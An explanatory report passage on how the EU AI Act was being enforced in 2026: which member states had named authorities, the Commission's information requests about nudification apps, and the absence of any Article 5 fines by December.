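The rules on fines have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office and national authorities began enforcement on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Member states had to name their authorities by August 2025, but the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found only eight of the 27 on the Commission's list of national contact points in March 2026.

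In April, the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* still listed eight countries: Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain. The last three were awaiting final national approval. Countries missing from the list may have chosen an authority without completing the formalities. In June, the tracking website artificialintelligenceact.eu rated the situation as clear in nine countries, partly clear in 12 and unclear in six.

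The December total is probably higher. Germany was missing from the April list, but the Bundesnetzagentur's *Single Point of Contact* now describes a German contact point. Köver reports that the agency took on its supervisory role in the summer and received more than 40 new posts. Denmark had still not named a supervisor in early August, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). Where no authority is ready, people can still enforce the newest bans directly in court, according to the European Commission.

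In its most visible step so far, the Commission used the Digital Services Act, not the AI Act, to send information requests to Google Play, Google Search, Apple's App Store and Meta on 2 December 2026. It asked how they assess and limit the spread of nudification apps through their services. These companies may help people find the apps, but the requests are not findings that anyone has broken Article 5. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, but there is no sign that this concerned a prohibited practice.

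No authority appears to have announced an investigation or fine under Article 5 by early December 2026, and there is no known court ruling on it. Limited resources may be one reason. Uuk cites New York Times reporting that staff and budget constraints have hampered enforcement and that the AI Office's safety unit has only about 40 people. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has also criticised the level of enforcement.

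Some cases may be under way without public notice. The AI Office must publish its final decisions and any commitments it makes binding, but the Act does not require it to announce when it opens an investigation. National authorities must report to the Commission every year on the prohibited practices they found and what they did about them, and those reports could reveal cases that never led to a fine.
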